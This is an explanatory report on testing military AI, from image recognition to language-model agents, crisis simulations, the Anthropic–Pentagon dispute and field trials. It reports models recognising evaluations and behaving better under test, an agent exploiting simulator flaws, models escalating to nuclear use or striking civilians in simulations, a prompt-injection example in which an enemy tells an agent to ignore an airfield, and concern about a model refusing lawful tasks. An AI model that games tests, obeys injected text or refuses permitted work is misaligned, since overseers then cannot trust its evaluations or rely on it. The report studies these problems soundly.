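The shares must add up to 100%. Suppose a model is trained to recognize only guns, trucks and ambulances, and is given a picture of a combine harvester. If its internal scores for the three categories are 6, 2 and 1, it outputs "gun" with 98% confidence. That figure reflects how much higher the harvester scored as a gun than as a truck or an ambulance, not how often such objects are guns. Developers can add a "none of these" category, but they can't supply training pictures of everything the model might be shown.

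Testers call a model *calibrated* if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern neural networks were often overconfident, and that dividing all of a model's internal scores by one suitable number largely corrected this on ordinary test pictures. Dividing the harvester's scores by two would reduce the model's confidence from 98% to 82%, which is still far too high. Ovadia and colleagues tested such corrections in 2019 on increasingly distorted pictures and found that good calibration on ordinary pictures didn't carry over to distorted ones. Averaging several separately trained models worked better, though their calibration also got worse as the distortion grew.

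A model's confidence scores can also be too high when targets are rarer in the field than in testing. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half of the objects are targets. In an area where one object in 100 is a target, an alert marked "95%" has only a 16% chance of being right, even if the objects themselves look just like those in the test. An operator can't work this out from the screen without knowing how common targets are in both the test set and the area.

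Other methods are designed to recognise unfamiliar pictures directly. One that Pinelis described measures how far a new picture lies from everything in the training data. To test such a method, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar pictures and count how many of each it flags. These methods generally do well when the unfamiliar pictures are very different, such as handwritten digits among photographs of animals. They do worse when the new object resembles a known one, such as a harvester that looks like a gun, which is the dangerous case for a weapon. The National Academies conclude that AI models cannot robustly detect unfamiliar data.

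A method can also give false warnings. If it wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects, an operator who surveys 10,000 of them will get 500 false warnings. The method may still be worth using, because low confidence often points to mistakes in familiar conditions, so a drone that refuses to attack when its confidence is low will probably hit fewer wrong targets. But high confidence is weak evidence of safety in a new place. Pierson writes that there is "limited doctrine" for handling confidence scores, so an operator may have no rule for how to act on a score of 91%.

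### What a benchmark can support

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled pictures with fixed scoring rules. It is good for comparing models if they all get the same pictures and the same treatment. Bedient (2022), in *Algorithm and Software group collaboration project*, describes work with the US laboratory Sandia on a framework for such comparisons, which differences in data and output formats can make unfair.

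Suppose model A is right on 920 of 1,000 independent pictures and model B on 890. On 60 of the pictures only A is right, and on 30 only B is. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests, so a buyer can reasonably conclude that A is better on pictures like these. B might still be better in snow. Neither score is enough to predict how many of a drone's attacks will hit civilians, because that also depends on how common civilian vehicles are, what threshold the unit chooses and what the enemy does.

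The same recognition error also matters more in some places than in others, but a benchmark scores it the same everywhere. Military planners told Manson they would accept less accurate recognition in a stretch of ocean that civilian ships had left than in a city (Bateman and Manson 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

NGA has started to use laboratory tests to accredit computer-vision models. It launched a pilot programme (DefenseScoop, 2024) and had accredited two models by 2025, according to MeriTalk. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process, after which a model counts as vetted for operational use. This is much slower than the pace in Ukraine in 2022, when US officers asked companies to retrain models overnight. The agency could run each new version on the same pictures within hours and reject it if it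 did worse than the accredited one, but someone would have to test it in the field to find out how often it goes wrong there.

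## Tests of language-model agents for command and targeting

Testers can compare an image model's label with the correct one, but often nobody has a correct answer to compare with a language-model agent's result. Such agents, including those in the Pentagon's Agent Network, may also take dozens of steps to answer one request and hand some of those steps to other agents.

### Why agents are harder to test

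Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to draw up a strike option, and each step has a 99% chance of being right. If errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the option, only 0.99^40, or 67%, of the options would be sound. Real errors aren't independent, because an agent may correct an earlier mistake or carry it into later steps. Testers therefore have to examine whole chains of steps, and there are far too many to try. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps can follow almost 10 million different sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

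Grading only the final answer makes the test easier but misses errors in the steps that led to it. An agent might correctly recommend striking a missile battery based on a week-old report, only because the battery had not moved. Next time, the same steps could lead to a strike on an empty field or on a family that has since moved in.

Agents also choose their own sources. If testers jam a radar to see how an agent responds, it may start reading intercepted messages instead. The testers then can't easily tell whether the jamming or the change of source affected the result. Language models also sometimes treat text they retrieve as instructions, so an enemy could send a message telling the agent to ignore a certain airfield, hoping that the agent will read it and obey.

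Many agents keep notes between sessions. If testers erase the notes before each trial, 299 trials without a failure show how the agent behaves without notes, but a headquarters may be using one with six weeks of notes. If testers keep the notes, each trial changes the agent tested in the next. The zero-failure formula assumes independent trials of an unchanging system, so it doesn't give a bound on the failure rate of the agent in use in either case.

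### What existing tests take for granted

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how far current testing methods can justify confidence in such agents. The researchers, most of them from the AI Governance Taskforce at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and sorted them into four groups.

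| Group | What standard tests assume | Why an agent may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent puts together new combinations of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know what kinds of input the system will get | The agent picks its sources as it runs |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed | New tools and agents can join after approval |
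| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step depends on earlier ones, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without a software update |
| Stability | The goal stays the same | The agent splits a goal into smaller ones and may reorder them |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help to predict the whole | Agents often pass each other free text, which has no fixed format |
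| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | The agent changes, works fast and delegates |

Richard and colleagues say that agents weaken all eight assumptions. A test team can therefore run every required test, report the results honestly, and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. For composability, the researchers cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

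### Two command scenarios

The team worked through five imagined uses of agents in headquarters. In one, an agent keeps a shared map of the sea up to date for a group of warships. It draws on ships' radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports, and chooses which of these sources to query to fill gaps in the map. The map's completeness depends partly on the agent's estimate of what is missing. If the agent doesn't identify a gap behind an island, it won't query a source about that area, and the map will show officers empty water there.

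The agent also keeps its memory when one watch officer relieves another. It passes on its inferences together with observations, without marking which is which. On Monday it might infer from a contact's speed that the contact is a fishing boat, and on Thursday a new officer would see "fishing boat" on the map without being told that nobody has looked at the contact. The software version hasn't changed, so no rule requires a new test. Resetting the memory would restore the system that the testers approved, but it would also remove the continuity the navy bought it for.

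In another scenario, a campaign-planning agent receives an objective and divides the work among three subagents, which handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection. It then merges their work into options for the commander. Two headquarters that enter the same information may get different plans even if neither has made a mistake. To judge the system, testers have to run it many times and measure how widely the plans differ.

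The subagents can also each do their own part well and still produce a bad plan together. One may write a supply plan in which a brigade moves on Tuesday, while another writes a strike plan in which it moves on Thursday. Testing each of the three subagents separately would not reveal the conflict. Human planners used to catch such conflicts when they talked to each other, but here the agent does the coordinating.

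Like agents, staff officers choose their own sources, remember things wrongly and write different plans from the same orders, yet armed forces let them work without a formula for their reliability. This is a fair argument against demanding near-certainty from agents. But armed forces have long experience of how officers go wrong, and Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on the same one or two models can all fail together. A reasonable test would give agents and experienced staffs the same exercises and have judges compare the plans without knowing who wrote them.

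### Ten claims that testers might support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim about a whole system, such as "this planning agent is reliable". They think testers could recover some confidence by making narrower claims, provided that the methods mature, and they set out ten:

- **For specifiability:** the force trusts the agent only in a stated role and setting; testers can recognise an unsafe chain of steps even if the final answer looks acceptable; and software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect.
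- **For stability:** testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified; and corrections reach every affected part of the system in time.
- **For composability:** testers measure how far the assembled system departs from what tests of its parts suggested; they can observe and test the messages between agents; they can trace a failure to its origin; and they can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

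The claim about written rules is probably the easiest to support. In a third scenario, an agent that reassigns units as the situation changes might move a maintenance unit between two depots, or move the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A standard test could class both actions as "reassign a unit" and sample only the harmless one. A simple checker could block any reassignment of a screening unit in the two hours before an attack unless an officer approves it. Like a geofence monitor on a drone, the checker would work whatever the model proposed, but it would catch only dangers someone had thought of.

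Detecting a change in an agent's behaviour can take many test runs. Suppose an agent asks for human confirmation in 38 of 100 runs, and a month later in 30 of 100. If its behaviour had not changed, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance nearly one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 38% to 30%, testers would need about 550 runs before and 550 after, all on comparable tasks. An agent that learns from each day's work may change again before they finish.

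People are slow at grading the chains, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. In the first test of these judges against expert labels, none did well on every type of task, according to Richard and colleagues. In other work, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The team recommends using these judges to sort through results rather than to certify a system.

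Some evidence about an agent can be gathered only after it is fielded. For example, a force could keep an unchanged copy of the agent it approved, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in use. Approval would then have an expiry date, and a named official would be responsible for renewing or withdrawing it. This makes sense for software that changes in service, but a headquarters would be using the agent before the evidence was complete.

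The review team inferred the problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and did not test any agents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, and many of the proposed methods have not been validated in a military headquarters. Most importantly, the team did not assess whether operators can supervise the agents. That would require experiments with operators and a stable measure of how the agent behaves, because judging whether an operator trusts a system too much requires knowing how often the system is right. The Pentagon has promised both rigorous testing and human decisions for Agent Network, and the review addresses only the testing.

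### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested language models by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), most models escalated, even in scenarios that began without conflict, and their escalations were sudden and hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed significantly when the scenario changed.

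The largest of these experiments, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how often a model gives different answers to the same prompt. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the choices ran from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

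The answers were less erratic than the 43% figure suggests. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on only about 44% of prompts. At least four of its five answers would agree on about 84% of prompts, but the actual figure was 67%, so some prompts must have produced much more mixed answers. The researchers also used a setting that allows considerable randomness and shuffled the options each time. A stricter setting might reduce the variation, though Richard and colleagues note that language models can vary even under settings that users expect to give identical answers.

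Consistency doesn't make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this gap bias, because some of it may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

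*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported very different results from a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

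GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. An official who had seen only the games without a deadline might have approved it as a cautious adviser. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two effects. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, a random "accident" built into the game had escalated its chosen action to that level.

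GPT-5.2 was also one of the eight models in Jensen's experiment, where every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers. It looked restrained there but dangerous in Payne's games, so a model's escalation rate is hard to interpret without a description of the set-up. Models in Payne's games competed to win, and those facing certain defeat had little to lose. For each of Jensen's questions, they recommended one action and were not shown the result.

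Newer models seem better at strategy, but they still react strongly to how the problem is worded. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eight escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, while wording that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation. The newer experiments differ too much in design from those of 2024 to show whether models have become less likely to escalate, and developers have since released newer models.

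In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), language models acted as agents in a simulated conflict, and every model attacked some civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. That difference would matter to a buyer, but the experiment tested general-purpose models rather than a targeting system with its own data, rules and human approval.

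Simulated crises can't show how often a fielded agent would give bad advice, because the situations are not a random sample of real ones and experts would disagree about the right answer in many of them. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so they can't say whether agreement on 43% of prompts is lower than it would be among a group of generals. Most of these experiments also put the model in the role of leader, whereas Agent Network prepares options for officers, who may ask questions, reject all the options or pick the top one. The simulations are still useful as warnings. If the advice changes because of a difference in wording that shouldn't matter, testers have found a fault without needing to know the right answer.

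### Models that recognise a test

Recent frontier models often recognise when someone is evaluating them. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their newest models showed more signs of this than earlier ones, and Anthropic said that this recognition makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the test does not measure how the model would behave in real use.

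Suppose an agent breaks a targeting rule in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 10% of all other runs. If it correctly identifies 90% of tests, testers will measure an error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. In a real war, the rate will be 10% if the agent never classifies a run as a test. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%.

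Military headquarters practise for war against invented enemies on the same screens they would use in a real war, so an agent could mistake a real attack for an exercise. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying recorded data from real operations. They can also check whether an agent behaves differently in runs where its written reasoning mentions a test, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

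In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes that involved models' hacking abilities. Richard and colleagues think these failures show that the field's testing is still largely ad hoc and lacks engineering standards. An armed force that buys a model therefore can't rely on the developer's test results alone, even if it trusts the developer.

### The dispute over Claude

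In 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon, its largest military customer, that AI wasn't ready for one of the uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open. The Pentagon was already using Claude with Maven. In a conversation with Bateman, Manson says that language models there were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images. Anthropic accepted this kind of work, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

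In January the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of rights. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company objected to autonomous weapons because it considers AI not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department responded in writing that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

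On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began to remove Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It still required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

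Hegseth had made the two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

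Neither side's reported arguments include an error rate or a test result for Claude in a weapon. Anthropic offered its judgement as the developer, which deserves some weight because the company knows its models well and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, and a developer's opinion can't replace a test under battlefield conditions.

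The Pentagon raised a different reliability concern, that Claude might refuse to work. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, likewise objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Testers could measure part of this risk by giving the model several thousand lawful military tasks and counting the refusals, but the reports mention no such count.

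At an appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called Claude "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic could have used the same terms itself. The judges suggested that this unpredictability helped to justify treating Claude as a supply risk. The unpredictability is at least as good a reason to keep such a model out of a weapon that chooses its own targets.

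The Pentagon has a reasonable case that a supplier's contract is the wrong place to settle the matter. Anthropic doesn't know where or how a force would use a weapon, and a permanent ban would exclude even a weapon that had passed every test. But the phrase "all lawful purposes" doesn't settle it either, because whether an attack is lawful depends partly on the weapon's error rate, which neither side had measured in public.

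The closest public evidence supports caution, though none of it comes from testing Claude in a weapon. General-purpose language models attacked civilian objects in simulations, and Manson reports that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the US military's autonomous drones. The courts did not have to weigh this evidence to decide whether Hegseth had the legal power to exclude Anthropic and whether the government had used its power to punish the company for its views.

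## Field trials and operational tests

Field trials test the complete weapon in a real place, with people using it. They can reveal problems that a laboratory test of a recognition model cannot, such as vibration shaking a drone's camera, a radio dropping out or a soldier misreading the screen. Field trials are slow and expensive, so test teams do most of their work in simulators and use a limited number of live trials to check the simulation results.

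### From the simulator to ordinary troops

The developers of a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles, for example, first run its software in a simulation, where they can fly it millions of times and a crash destroys no hardware. They look for gross errors, such as a drone that keeps circling a burning tree, and for conditions that should be tested live. They then run the software on the drone's own small computer, on a bench, to see whether it still makes decisions fast enough.

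In *developmental testing*, engineers fly the drone on a range and check whether it meets its specification. They might record how far away it detects a vehicle and what it does when the radio link fails. They control the conditions as far as they can, and they expect to find faults and fix them.

*Operational testing* shows whether ordinary troops can carry out a realistic mission with the drone while an opposing team jams it and puts out decoys. US law requires field tests "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon suits "typical military users", according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The typical user matters because a soldier fresh from the US Army's three-week course on attack drones may not know to avoid launching into low sun, as an engineer who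 built the drone would.

Testers can also mix real and simulated equipment. For example, a real drone can fly over an empty range while a computer feeds it signals from 50 simulated enemy drones. This allows tests that would be too dangerous or expensive with real enemy drones, but the tested drone's responses are only as realistic as the signals.

Separate developmental and operational tests suit a weapon that engineers finish before troops receive it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found no clear line between the two for AI, because developers keep retraining learned models. It also found that the US Air Force was testing its AI projects largely by ad hoc methods. The Air Force had not yet bought modern AI through its standard process for major programmes.

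### What the Pentagon tells testers to do

The Department of Defense has since published three documents on the subject. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) give advice on developmental tests.

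Under the manual's most useful rule, developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers, who keep a fourth to themselves. That fourth set has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples, and it should grow over time.

Testers have good reason to add pictures to the set, because reusing the same ones can inflate scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which is right 90% of the time, and the testers report every version's score on the same 1,000 secret pictures. The best version could score almost 92% by luck alone. If the developer keeps that version, its score overstates how well it will do on new pictures, even though nobody outside the test team has seen the secret ones.

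The manual also requires testers to examine the model inside the complete system, because developers often compress a model to fit a weapon's small computer, and this can change its answers. Testers must assess whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice and respond when it does something unexpected. After the system is fielded, testers must support ways to detect changes in the incoming data and to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

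The February guidebook acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output a great deal, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers join a project at the beginning, while they can still get an untestable requirement rewritten. It also recommends that they help decide how troops will use the system, since a restriction on its use may be easier to test than a claim that it works everywhere.

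### Problems without a method

The manual mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples. It explicitly excludes generative AI, which rules out language-model agents such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network. It also excludes *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train AI pilots, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The manual says it will cover both when test procedures for them mature. The February guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

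For autonomous systems, the September guidebook estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action could easily reach billions or trillions. Fifteen such factors with five settings each give 5^15, or about 30 billion, combinations. With combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual suggests, about 50 well-chosen flights can include every possible pair of settings, such as snow with low sun. But any three factors have 125 combinations of settings, and 50 flights can include at most 50 of them. A drone that fails only when snow, low sun and a dirty lens occur together could easily pass.

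Some systems could keep learning after troops receive them. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might include good roads. Such a system can also lose the ability to handle rare but important situations. Test results therefore describe the system only as it was when tested. The guidebook recommends continuous testing and run-time limits, but it offers no way to predict what the system will learn next.

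Troops also find new uses for their weapons. The American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was meant for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Those crews could judge for themselves whether the new technique worked, whereas with an autonomous weapon, testers would probably have to establish that a new use worked before troops adopted it.

The guidebook says that measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are still immature. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as the Maven software. It does not claim that its methods are sufficient, which is honest but leaves an approving official without a standard for when testing is complete.

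The Pentagon can also drop some of its own requirements. In January 2026 it created a Barrier Removal Board to speed up the adoption of AI. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the board can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Much of the manual's advice on AI is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive it.

### An AI pilot in a real fighter

The X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, was used for the best-known field trials of a combat aircraft flown by AI. DARPA began with simulated dogfights, in which AI agents beat human pilots five times out of five. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) notes that those agents had not yet learned to obey safety rules, including the limits that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Their wins therefore came in an easier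 task than flying a real jet.

Developers first loaded their agents into the X-62A in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights. In the last stage it flew for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot, first defending and then attacking. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

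*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the 21 flights, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

Such rapid changes would have been reckless without the two pilots in the cockpit. They switched between agents to compare them and could disconnect the AI at any time, though they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the software kept changing, so the results don't amount to 21 successful trials of one system. An attack drone has no pilot on board to take over, so a comparable flight would require much stronger evidence that its software is safe.

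Officials declined to say how often the AI had won. They said they wanted to show that they could test AI agents safely in close air combat, and the results support that. The trial provides little evidence about targeting, because the agents faced a known opponent and did not have to decide whether it was hostile.

In April 2026 the X-62A flew a harder test, in which agents had to reach a live target using data from a real infrared sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 training jet, and *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes the set-up. Working out a success rate would require the number of attempts and some measure of how evasively the T-38 flew. Even a high success rate wouldn't show that the agents could tell an enemy aircraft from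 an airliner.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the standard fleet, with a person supervising. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a run-time safety limiter for the X-62A passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, including attempts by the pilot to break its limits. A human pilot flew those tests, not an AI agent.

### Drone boats and a drone contest

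US Navy trials of drone boats ran into problems in 2025. Reuters reported that during a test off California in July, one boat stalled because of a software fault. While officials tried to fix it, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side and jumped over its deck. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

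A person with direct knowledge of the incidents attributed them to software failures and human error, including faulty communication between the boats and outside control software. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats using software from the defence company Anduril stopped carrying out commands during a Navy exercise in May 2025. Sailors warned that lives were in danger. Anduril replied that frequent failures are a normal part of developing technology quickly.

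Anduril has a point, since sailors don't have to discover a fault in a war if it shows up first off California. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that developers will hide failures if the public punishes every failed test. Wood was responding to a widely reported story about a test that never took place, in which a simulated Air Force drone killed its operator.

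The boats failed at basic tasks, apparently without an enemy trying to stop them. The reports describe stalled boats and collisions, so they don't show how the software would behave under jamming or whether it could tell a warship from a fishing boat. The September guidebook warns that parts which work well separately may fail together, and these trials look like an example.

A high score in a field contest can be just as hard to interpret. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which has more than $1 billion in contracts to award, a drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter scored 99.3 out of 100. Steckler reports that it finished more than ten points ahead of the next entry. The score included ease of use and speed of production, so it is not a hit rate. The winning drone also sends its signals through an optical fibre, so radio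 jamming can't cut its link. The contest was useful for choosing what to buy, but it shows little about how reliably an AI drone would choose targets after losing its link.

### Checking a simulator against real flights

Live trials cover so few situations that much of the evidence about a weapon has to come from simulation. To check a simulator, testers make a set of live flights, run the simulator under the same conditions and compare the results. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average.

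Suppose an operator has time to check a target only if the drone detects it from at least 400 metres away. In live flights, the average detection distance is 600 metres, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 120 metres. The simulator gives the same average but a standard deviation of only 40 metres. If both sets of distances follow a bell curve, the drone will detect about 5% of targets too late in live flights, but fewer than one in a million in the simulator.

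Testers can also look at the simulator's errors flight by flight. If it overestimates the weapon's performance whenever the sun is low, it probably leaves out glare. Its designers can add glare and adjust it until the results match, but testers then need new flights to check the corrected version, because agreement with the flights used for the adjustment proves very little.

An agent trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. For example, if simulated aircraft lose too little speed in tight turns, the agent may turn tightly far too often, and tests in the same simulator would reward this habit. The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulators, along with real data and, where practical, the exact software that the weapon will use. Some of that software works properly only at normal speed, so testers can't always simulate years of flying overnight.

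A simulator that matches every live flight may still be wrong about conditions those flights didn't cover. Suppose all the live flights took place in clear weather. One simulator predicts that the drone will detect vehicles from 600 metres in fog, and another predicts 150 metres. If both give the right distance in clear weather, the live data can't show which is right about fog.

The laws of motion limit how wrong a prediction about a falling bomb can be between two tested heights. According to the guidebook, learned components may have no comparable physical model. More flights in clear weather would increase confidence in the simulator only for clear weather.

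Ordinary software can fail in the same way. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and their computers crashed. They lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. Wood notes that the code apparently couldn't handle the change of date. Thousands of hours of flying elsewhere would not have revealed this fault. Testers who approve a simulator should therefore state the conditions for which they have live data. Outside those conditions, the simulator's results are useful mainly for choosing where to fly next.

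### Why testing is slow

*Safe and Effective* (Wallin 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), traces many testing problems to decisions developers make long before testing begins. Testers may not know which parts of a system use AI, so Wallin wants contracts to require companies to disclose this. Wallin also wants the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools, because projects otherwise build their own.

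Developers and testers may also measure the wrong thing. Wallin notes that technical scores may not correspond directly to how well a system performs in a mission. For example, a new model might recognise more vehicles but take two seconds longer to do it, by which time the drone has flown past them. Wallin therefore recommends that developers, testers and operators keep revising the measures together.

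Wallin also proposes that safety rules for tests take more account of the fact that uncrewed vehicles have nobody on board. This could make tests faster and more demanding. The accident with the support boat shows that such rules would still have to protect people nearby.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, said at the launch of the CNAS study that the department was "not well postured yet" to test AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

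Steckler, writing for Carnegie, describes testing as one of eight bottlenecks that slow the military's use of AI. Testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. It can also take years. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew about a year after the 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and the Navy gave up the aircraft in 2024.

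Rushing weapons into service also causes problems. Steckler attributes the poor performance of American Switchblade attack drones in Ukraine to initial tests that did not prepare them for the jamming there. An untested system may also go unused. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of a US warship delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

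Automation can't remove the whole bottleneck, because validation also depends on how fast human evaluators work. The Pentagon has nevertheless sharply cut its operational testing office. Steckler recommends modernising tests instead of abolishing them, and investing in test sites and in teams that try to make systems fail.

### Testing in service

Ukraine has moved much of its testing to the front. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that the risk of failures didn't worry the troops because they "simply stop using" anything that goes bad.

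Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office, make a more cautious case for testing software in service. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* proposes that front-line units try out small updates alongside proven systems, in a controlled and reversible way. No test range can reproduce every kind of jamming or terrain, and users notice problems that engineers miss. A force that waits for a complete test may also receive software that no longer suits the enemy it faces. But Schmidt and Guertin don't think these trials can replace independent tests, without which serious flaws may be discovered only in combat.

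The objection to testing new versions in the field is that troops and civilians bear the risk. A soldier whose drone goes off course can be killed while guiding it, or lose a position the drone was supposed to defend. A commander can warn soldiers that a version is new and train them for its likely failures, but the people living in the area get no warning and have no say. After a mistaken strike, developers can't undo the harm by restoring the old software.

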